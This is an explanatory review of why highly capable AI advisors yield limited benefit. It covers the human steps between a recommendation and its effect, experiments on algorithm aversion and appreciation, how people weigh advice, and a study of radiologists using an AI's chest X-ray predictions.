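# Human adoption as a limit on the benefits of highly capable AI advisors

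## From a correct recommendation to a benefit

An AI advisor recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person or an organization, unlike an automated system, which acts by itself. Hospitals run software that warns of a patient's decline, lenders run models that recommend which applications to refuse, and researchers have tested a language model that comments on clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics. AI advisors appeal to organizations because a person keeps control, and because a person and a machine together might decide better than either would alone. Often they do not, and in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to many studies in which the human–AI team did worse than the AI by itself.

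The benefit of advice depends on what people do with it as well as on its quality. An advisor can make a correct recommendation that changes nothing, because several people have to act on it before it affects anyone's life.

### The path of one recommendation

Suppose that software reads a chest scan, finds a small nodule and recommends a second scan in six months. For the patient to benefit, the doctor has to consult the software, see the recommendation while there is still time to act, understand it and agree with it. The doctor, a department head or an insurer then has to approve the scan, someone has to book it, and the patient has to turn up. The second scan also has to make a difference, and if the nodule is an old scar, the patient gains only reassurance.

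Medical researchers were studying the steps between good advice and benefit to patients long before AI advisors existed. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between research and better patient outcomes, starting with the clinician's awareness of the research. In 1978 T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization proposed measuring health services in a similar way, by how many people get through each stage of care and not only by how many live near a clinic. Tanahashi's paper was hardly cited for thirty years, according to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*.

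It is easy to underrate how often recommendations fail after people have accepted them. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (White, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) traced 593 follow-up recommendations that radiologists had sent to one large primary care practice in Boston. In 75 cases, the researchers found neither the follow-up nor a documented reason for omitting it. Only 26 of these lacked an agreed plan. In 43, everyone involved had agreed on what to do, but nobody ordered or scheduled it. In the other six, the patient cancelled or did not come. Distrust of machines played no part in these failures, because the recommendations came from human radiologists advising their own colleagues.

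The position of a recommendation in the report also mattered in Boston. The practice resolved 88.6% of recommendations in a dedicated field and 63.6% of those that radiologists wrote elsewhere in the text, though only 32 were in the second group.

A correct recommendation has to be seen in time to help. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within hours. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis-warning system from Johns Hopkins. Clinicians eventually entered an evaluation for 89% of them, but for only 53% within an hour. A warning can also come after clinicians already suspect the problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, a rival product in wide use, reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* notes that the figure fell to 63% when evaluators used only data from before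 clinicians suspected sepsis, so much of the model's apparent skill lay in flagging cases they already suspected.

### The arithmetic of the chain

Let *N* be the number of errors that an AI's good advice would correct if people acted on all of it. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the share of recommendations that survive each step, out of those that reached it. The benefit is then

*B* = *N* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

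The rates are conditional. The acceptance rate, for instance, counts only the warnings that somebody saw. One can therefore multiply the rates without assuming that the steps are independent.

In this simplified example, an AI's warnings would correct 1,000 errors if staff acted on all of them. Staff see 80% of the warnings, accept 50% of those they see and carry out 75% of those they accept. With no other losses, they see 800 warnings, accept 400 and correct 300 errors. The table compares a 10% better AI with gains of ten percentage points at each human step.

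| Change | Errors corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | – |
| The AI catches 1,100 errors | 330 | 30 |
| Staff see 90% of warnings | about 338 | about 38 |
| Staff carry out 85% of what they accept | 340 | 40 |
| Staff accept 60% of what they see | 360 | 60 |

A bottleneck is the step at which a given improvement yields the most. The gain from raising a step's rate by one percentage point is proportional to *B* divided by that rate, so it is always largest at the step with the lowest rate, which here is acceptance.

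The unit of improvement matters, however. A *proportional* gain of 10% is worth the same 30 errors anywhere in the chain, so raising acceptance from 50% to 55% does as much as raising the number of errors the AI catches from 1,000 to 1,100. For a manager, the sensible unit is a month of work or a sum of money. If nobody knows how to raise acceptance, but redesigning the screen would raise the share of warnings seen from 80% to 95%, the redesign is the better use of that time or money.

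HIV treatment is a real example of such a chain. Gardner, McLees and colleagues estimated in *The Spectrum of Engagement in HIV Care* (2011) that 79% of infected Americans knew of their infection and about 50% of those were in regular care. About 80% of the people in care needed antiretroviral drugs, 75% of those who needed them got them, and the drugs suppressed the virus in 80% of those treated. Multiplying these rates gives 19%, so about four in five infected people still had detectable virus even though the drugs worked well.

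The same researchers then raised one rate at a time to 90%. According to slides from Fast-Track Cities, a network of cities working against HIV, the total rose to 22% with better diagnosis, 34% with better engagement in care, 28% with wider treatment and 21% with more effective suppression. Making all four improvements together raised it to 66%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that any single improvement would have minimal impact, but this understates the effect of better engagement, which nearly doubled the total. More effective suppression, the nearest equivalent of a more capable AI, added the least.

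Such sums hold the other rates fixed, but in practice the rates interact. Staff may read a smaller share of warnings when the AI issues more of them, and a doctor who accepts advice reluctantly may be slow to act on it. The sums also count only good advice. Suppose the same AI issues 200 wrong warnings, each of which would turn a right decision into an error, and staff treat them just like the others. Staff then introduce 60 errors while correcting 300, a net benefit of 240. Raising acceptance to 60% for all warnings increases the net benefit to 288, a gain of 48, compared with 60 when only good advice is counted.

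### What makes a recommendation correct

A recommendation is correct if it was the best choice given the decision-maker's goals and the information available at the time, whatever the outcome. Suppose a nodule has a 5% chance of being cancer, and the patient regards a missed cancer as 100 times as bad as a needless scan. Skipping the scan then has an expected harm of 5, compared with 1 for having it, so the scan is the right advice. But a doctor who ignores that advice will see no harm 95 times in 100, and may well conclude that the software recommends too many scans. With the same 5% risk, the scan can be a mistake for a frail patient who would refuse cancer treatment anyway.

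Laboratory studies usually score advice against an answer key. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the common scheme, in which a person who starts out wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or stay wrong, and a person who starts out right can reject the AI's wrong advice or accept it. Guo and colleagues object that this scheme treats very different mistakes as the same. Following the AI when it was about as likely to be right as you were is a small error at worst, even if the advice turns out wrong, while following it when you were much more likely to be right is a serious one.

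One proposal is to compare the expected payoff of a person's decisions with that of an ideally rational person who sees the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, two doctors may each defer to the AI in half of the cases where they disagree with it, but one may do far better by choosing the right cases. A hospital that tracks only the acceptance rate would miss this difference.

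### Acceptance, adoption, use, adherence and diffusion

Writers on the subject use these words loosely, and a high figure for one can hide a low figure for another.

In this chain, *acceptance* is a person's agreement with a particular recommendation. Management researchers use the word more broadly. In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a review of 197 articles, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) take it to mean an employee's willingness to use an AI tool at all. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or organization to start using a technology. *Use* is how often and how intensively people work with it. Buying a licence is adoption, but it doesn't guarantee much use. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, while most were still running pilots.

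*Adherence* is the share of recommendations that recipients follow. In a study of doctors at a Khartoum teaching hospital, *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, 92% knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but adherence was 38%.

Low adherence sometimes reflects good judgment. A doctor may look up a guideline, judge rightly that it does not fit the patient and do something else. *Beyond the threshold* warns that a study of overt behavior alone will count that doctor as someone who never adopted the guideline. In the Boston radiology data, White and colleagues counted 87% of recommendations as resolved, but the recommended action took place in only about 74% of cases. Most of the difference comes from cases where clinicians documented that the follow-up was unnecessary or chose an alternative.

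High adherence can mislead too. Suppose 800 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations match what the doctor already planned to do. If the doctor follows those 800 and 50 of the other 200, adherence is 85%. Yet the doctor followed the AI in only a quarter of the disagreements, which are the only cases where it could change a decision. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

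*Diffusion* is the social process by which adoption spreads and institutions change to fit the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the time users need to learn a tool from the time needed for legal and organizational changes, which require collective action. To show how slow these changes can be, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

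### Adoption gaps and capability gaps

An impressive AI can produce little benefit for two reasons. In an *adoption gap*, the AI could already do the job, but people or organizations fail to use it, follow it or act on its advice, which lowers the human rates in the chain. In a *capability gap*, the AI cannot yet do the whole job, which lowers *N*.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) argues that adoption limits the benefits of AI. It defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them, and measures it by how much computation ChatGPT uses for reasoning for each subscriber. Among people on the same $20 plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much as the median user. This is weak evidence of unrealized benefit, because the median user may have fewer hard problems. OpenAI also sells the product, and the analyst Benedict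 Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of such a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks clear product-market fit.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), calling slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs need. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that a human assistant can learn to read one laboratory's slides, and then learn other small tasks, without anyone building a training pipeline for each. He also borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, so an AI with the same abilities should too.

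A gap in an AI's capability can be mistaken for a gap in its adoption. Suppose an AI handles nine-tenths of an insurance claim well but cannot learn the firm's unwritten rules for the rest. If checking and finishing its work takes as long as doing the claim from scratch, the staff will stop using it. A survey will then show low use, and a consultant will prescribe training, even though the staff were right to stop.

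The immigrant comparison does not settle the general question, though. A highly skilled foreign surgeon still needs a licence, and a new employee has legal responsibility and a place in the hierarchy, which software lacks. Some adoption gaps are also plainly real. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, and that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. People had not been using these models because they had to select them from a menu.

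That episode suggests a test for whether adoption or the model limits the benefit. If changing the product or workflow raises the benefit while the model stays the same, there was an adoption gap. The old model fell short if people rely on a better one to good effect in the same workflow. One has to repeat the test as models change, and Patel's diagnosis was of the models of late 2025.

### What changes as advice improves

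As models improve, the human steps account for a larger share of the remaining loss. If the worked example has 2,000 errors in total, the AI that catches 1,000 of them leads to 300 corrections. Of the 1,700 errors left, the AI missed 1,000 and the human steps failed to correct 700. If the AI instead catches 1,900 and the human rates stay the same, corrections rise to 570 and 1,430 errors remain. The human steps account for 1,330 of those, or 93%.

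A more capable advisor may raise the human rates by explaining itself better, or by booking the scan itself and so removing a step. But there is no reason to expect them to reach 100%. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is about as well placed as an advisor can be, and it says that about 84% of its more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 have been implemented. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* estimates that implementing the agency's open recommendations, on all subjects, could produce hundreds of billions of dollars in financial benefits.

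If people waste enough good advice, it may seem better to remove the human steps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a level of AI ability above which the AI alone makes smaller errors than a person with the AI's help. In its model, people treat the AI's judgment and their own as independent evidence, even though both rest partly on the same information. If that overlap is heavy, the AI only has to be better than the person to pass the threshold. If people combined the evidence perfectly, there would be no threshold, because a person would always add something.

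The result concerns accuracy and assigns no value to having someone who can stop an AI that has gone wrong in a way nobody foresaw, so it does not show whether human approval of AI advice is a safeguard, a delay or both. It is also unclear whether, if AI systems began to improve very rapidly by doing AI research, slow adoption would hold back that takeoff or only its effects on everyone else.

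## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges the information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. He reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better than the experts. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas had an average advantage of 10%, according to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

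Many experts refused to believe such results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later wrote that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore note that such anecdotes were widely accepted decades before anyone tested them, and that the tests gave mixed results.

*Algorithm aversion* means relying on an algorithm less than on a human source, either another person or oneself, that is no more accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* means relying on advice more when it is said to come from an algorithm than when the same advice is said to come from a person. Researchers testing for aversion need to know how accurate both sources are, whereas those testing for appreciation can give everyone identical advice and vary only the stated source. The same person can show both by relying on a formula's advice more than a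 stranger's, but on their own less accurate judgment most of all.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played an admissions officer for an MBA program. They saw data on real past applicants, including test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted each applicant's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same data.

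The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's alongside them, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

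The researchers also ran an online version with 1,036 people, who ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The table shows how many people in each version chose the model. The counts come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which took them from the open data.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model, MBA task | Chose the model, airline task |
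|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who had seen the model perform were much less willing to bet on it, even though human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people similarly reluctant to rely on their own judgment. Pride cannot fully explain this, because the pattern held in another study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

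Dietvorst and colleagues trace the effect to a double standard. Watching the model err lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one. People also greatly overestimated both the model's accuracy and their own. In the airline task, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 themselves, but the true figure was about two.

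The size of the drop is a poor measure of how unreasonable people were, because the drop was largest in the MBA task, where the model's advantage was hard to see. The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78 over ten applicants, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. At those rates, the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer an average of 2.7 times in 15 practice rounds, and a participant would do so 2.1 times. Of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts, only 61 saw the model have a lower average error than they did.

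The airline task is better evidence of a mistake. Of the participants who saw both their own forecasts and the model's, about 90% saw the model do better, but most of the group still bet on themselves. *Replication report resources* mentions one published replication of this study, by Jung and Seiter (2021), with an effect of similar size.

### The same advice under another label

Logg and colleagues measured how far people move toward advice. Participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate. The weight on advice is

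(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it completely.

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed people's guesses. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Advice credited to an algorithm also had more influence when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%)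 and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to favor the human advice by 14 percentage points.

These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also tended to choose it. The finding in *Algorithm Aversion* concerns how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, though many later writers have cited it as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Even that finding may not hold everywhere. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments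 after seeing it make errors.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of people choosing between the algorithm and another participant chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. A doctor or loan officer who receives an AI's recommendation is usually choosing between that recommendation and their own judgment.

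In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public estimated the chances of events such as Britain formally starting its exit from the EU by a certain date. They received advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The public gave more weight to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals largely ignored it under either label, and were less accurate than the public when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. Because they also disregarded advice attributed to people, this is not strictly algorithm aversion, but an employer would still lose the benefit of good advice. The two groups differed in more than expertise, so the experiment cannot show that expertise caused the difference.

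People can appreciate an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In a further test, one group received advice from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and another received the guess of one person picked at random from the 314. People should have given the algorithm's advice nearly all the weight, but they gave it 34%, compared with 24% for the single guess. They lost most of the algorithm's advantage because they combined the evidence poorly, which can happen without any dislike of machines.

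### Capability and personalization

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when each pattern appears. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

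The results fit this account. People preferred the AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, a small effect) and the human everywhere else (*d* = −0.50, a medium effect). Here *d* is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks this down. The figures below leave out eight outliers, and positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

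| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Most of the studies behind the −0.50 concern tasks where the AI seemed *less* capable. Someone who prefers the more capable source is not averse to algorithms in any interesting sense, so the figure doesn't measure the size of a bias. The top right cell, which rests on only 27 effects, comes closest to real aversion, because people turned down an AI that seemed better at the job. A patient might accept that software reads scans more accurately than a doctor and still worry that it will overlook something unusual about their own case, and that worry may sometimes be correct.

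According to a more familiar theory, people accept machines for logical tasks and want humans for emotional ones. To test this, the researchers had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, and the ratings did not predict appreciation. The researchers' own account also leaves much unexplained. In the top left cell, 80% of new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could well find mild aversion even under the most favorable conditions.

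Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, in countries with low unemployment, and in studies where each participant dealt with only one of the two sources. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior, so a staff survey may overstate how much people will rely on an AI advisor.

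Another meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, compares people who only evaluate advice with people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources, while those who had to decide preferred human advice. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt remote or had little to do with them. A hospital could therefore find no resistance to AI advice when it asks patients to rate sample recommendations, but meet plenty of it once treatment begins.

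### What reduces aversion

People become more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts, even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with a new task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, and told them the model was off by 80 bikes on average. Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

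Being able to adjust the model's predictions also made people more accurate. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not change the predictions and 110 in the group that could change them by up to 50. It was 100 in a third group, whose members all saw the predictions and could change them freely. But the model's own average error was 80, so people's changes made its predictions less accurate on average. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions.

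When an organization lets staff adjust an AI's output, it loses some accuracy on the cases where staff would have followed the AI anyway and gains accuracy on the cases where they would have ignored it. Suppose that half the staff would reject a fixed model and make errors of 130, while the other half would follow it and make errors of 80, for an average of 105. If everyone would use an adjustable version and make errors of 100, allowing adjustment lowers the average error. If only a fifth would reject the fixed model, the average without adjustment is 90, and the organization would do better to keep the model fixed.

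Explaining the model had much less effect. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of their participants charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Of those who had a choice, 64% chose the model after seeing the charts and 60% chose it without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers estimate that detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed would take about 1,300 people. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Explaining the particular recommendation when people are making the decision might work better.

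*Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis by Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, covers 32 experiments with 89 effects. Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion had an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm was more effective, at 0.55, than changing the person or the algorithm. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend more research on simple measures, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

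Measures that increase the use of a good algorithm would presumably increase the use of a bad one just as much. In most of these experiments, the researchers know that the algorithm performs better than the participants, so they count more use as success. A manager who has not checked an AI's accuracy on local cases cannot assume that more use is better. If people can adjust the output, they can at least fix the errors they notice.

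Some of this research may also be unreliable. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), Jason Collins, who works on the use of AI in financial decisions, reports that he read hundreds of experimental papers in the field. Fewer than one in ten had openly available data, and few researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Small studies with flexible analyses tend to exaggerate effects, and a meta-analysis that pools them can exaggerate effects too. The evidence for the effect of adjustability is stronger than most, because Bohlen and colleagues registered their replication in advance.

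### Language models

Most of these findings concern older technology. The latest articles in the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis date from 2022 and cover technologies such as hiring algorithms, robo-advisors and service robots. A newer meta-analysis, Li, Lai and Wang's *From Tools to Agents* (2025), draws on 287 effects and more than 119,000 people. It found that people were still reluctant to accept AI in place of a human, but the reluctance was small and decreasing. The decline could reflect better systems, greater familiarity, or a change in the tasks researchers choose to study.

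Irlenbusch, an economist at the University of Cologne, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, including some on language models, in *Human Trust in AI* (2026). People reject useful AI because they find it opaque, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it, but they also follow AI that performs badly. Irlenbusch therefore rejects the views that people are generally averse to algorithms or generally appreciate them. The review concludes that researchers should study whether people's reliance on a system matches what it can do, and that the amount of use alone is weak evidence of this.

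Aversion has not vanished with language models, but the older experiments suggest it may take a different form. Participants in the MBA studies thought people were better than the model at treating each applicant as an individual. A chatbot that asks about someone's circumstances addresses that complaint, or appears to. Participants in those studies could also see the model's mistakes, because its predictions were shown next to the true results. A language model's wrong answer can be as well written as a right one, and the user may never find out it is wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. If they are right, people may trust a fluent advisor more than its accuracy justifies until an error becomes public, and then abandon it too quickly.

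### When avoiding an algorithm is a mistake

Rejecting an algorithm can be reasonable when its accuracy is uncertain. Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applications correctly and receives a new AI advisor with no track record. As far as the officer can tell, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, with 75% the best guess. If the officer must choose between the AI's judgment and their own, it makes sense to ignore the AI, even if its accuracy later turns out to be 88%. Ignoring it counts as aversion only once several hundred tracked cases have established that accuracy, when the officer would make about eight more errors per hundred applications than the AI.

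Many experiments cannot distinguish these situations because they ask people to choose between "an algorithm" and "a human" in an imagined scenario. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly on such choices across a range of settings. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, so their first answer was partly a guess about how good the algorithm was. Many others did not move, perhaps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Irlenbusch points out that resistance to AI can rest on principle, such as a concern for dignity.

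People may prefer a human forecaster even when they know that an algorithm is more accurate on average. Research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that this is because human accuracy varies more. A human may do very badly but also has a chance of being almost exactly right, which makes choosing one a sensible gamble if only a near-perfect forecast is worth anything. But this does not explain the airline task, where people thought the model was more likely than themselves to be exactly right and often still rejected it.

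A choice in an experiment also differs from a decision at work. Participants respond to a scenario once, with little at stake and no colleagues watching, while an employee may see hundreds of recommendations from the same AI, learn where it fails and have to answer for the result. Some employees will override an AI that they know has better judgment than they do, because agreeing with it makes them look unskilled, as in the theoretical model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024). More evidence of the AI's accuracy would not stop them, although their behavior looks the same as distrust.

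The loan officer's caution can also become a mistake if the officer ignores an untested AI and never checks its recommendations, because then the officer won't find out if it is better. The lender could record the AI's recommendations for a few months without showing them to anyone, then compare them with the officer's decisions and with whether the borrowers repaid. Among the approved loans, this would show how many of the bad ones and how many of the good ones the AI would have refused. It would not show whether the applicants the officer turned away would have repaid.

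## How people weigh AI advice against their own judgment

Someone who willingly consults an AI still has to decide how much to change their own view. They can shift toward the advice of an AI that is usually right and end up no more accurate than before. Explaining how this happens requires a measure of how far people shift toward advice and a standard for how far they should.

### Weight on advice

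The weight on advice is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Logg and colleagues used it to compare human and algorithmic advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

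If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, their best joint estimate is halfway between their individual estimates. *Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, 2019) contrasts this 50% rule with the observed average, in which people move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Some people have good reason to trust themselves more than their advisor, but people cannot all be more accurate than one another.

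The measure has limits. An average weight of 30% could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or that three people in ten adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. When the advice matches the first estimate, the weight is undefined, even though the agreement should make people more confident. The measure also doesn't show the right weight, which depends on how much the advisor knows that the person does not.

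### The Bayesian benchmark

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, researchers can ask people for a probability before and after they see the AI's output and compare the change with Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's output is if the patient has pneumonia than if not, *given what the doctor already knows*. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the same benchmark and points out that the order of the evidence should not matter.

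Suppose a doctor reads an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The AI then gives an output that is 16 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without. If the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, the odds of pneumonia rise from 1:4 to 16:4, which is a probability of 80%.

But the doctor and the AI have looked at the same image, so the doctor may have already accounted for most of what the AI detected. Among patients whose X-rays look like this one to the doctor, the AI's output might be only twice as common when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. The right odds are then 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. The AI displays the same number whether or not the doctor has already accounted for what it detected.

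*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives how the right weights depend on this overlap. If the person and the AI are equally well informed, each one's evidence should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the logarithmic scale, where λ is the overlap. Each gets full weight when there is no overlap and half weight when their evidence is identical, so that the same evidence counts only once. People who ignore the overlap give the AI the same weight whatever λ is.

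### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists against this benchmark. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

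The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition on a list. It had no access to clinical histories. The radiologists used a slider to report their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored both the AI and the radiologists against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital.

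Of the 227 participants, 159 read each patient's X-ray once. Another 33 read X-rays from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings, to show how the same person reads the same X-ray with and without the AI. The last 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients who had a condition above patients who did not. A statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have beaten 86% of them, so using both could have helped. The radiologists responded to the AI, and the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not significantly improve and they took about 4% longer. Having the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

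Distrust does not explain this well, because only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate. The average also combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when they were unsure themselves. It made them worse when the AI was unsure, and when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. A Bayesian who understood the AI would not do worse in any of these groups, since they could ignore an uninformative prediction.

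### Two errors in combining evidence

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to their reported probabilities:

log [*p*ₕ(ω = 1 | *s*ᴬ, *s*ᴴ) ÷ *p*ₕ(ω = 0 | *s*ᴬ, *s*ᴴ)] = *b* · log [πₕ(*s*ᴬ | ω = 1, *s̃*) ÷ πₕ(*s*ᴬ | ω = 0, *s̃*)] + *d* · log [πₕ(ω = 1 | *s*ᴴ) ÷ πₕ(ω = 0 | *s*ᴴ)]

Here ω is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not, *s*ᴬ is the AI's signal, and *s*ᴴ is radiologist *h*'s own information. The radiologist's beliefs are *p*ₕ, and the true probabilities are πₕ. The left side is the log of the radiologist's odds after seeing the AI's signal. On the right, *b* is the weight on the AI's likelihood ratio, *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own odds, and *s̃* is whatever the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the AI adds. The equation is Bayes' rule when *b* = *d* = 1 and *s̃* = *s*ᴴ.

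*Automation neglect* means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own (*b* < *d* in the model), and *automation bias* means giving it too much. *Signal dependence neglect* means treating the AI's judgment and one's own as independent evidence when they are not (*s̃* is empty in the model).

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent. This model had a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 29 and 32 for two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. Statistical tests rejected both of those versions.

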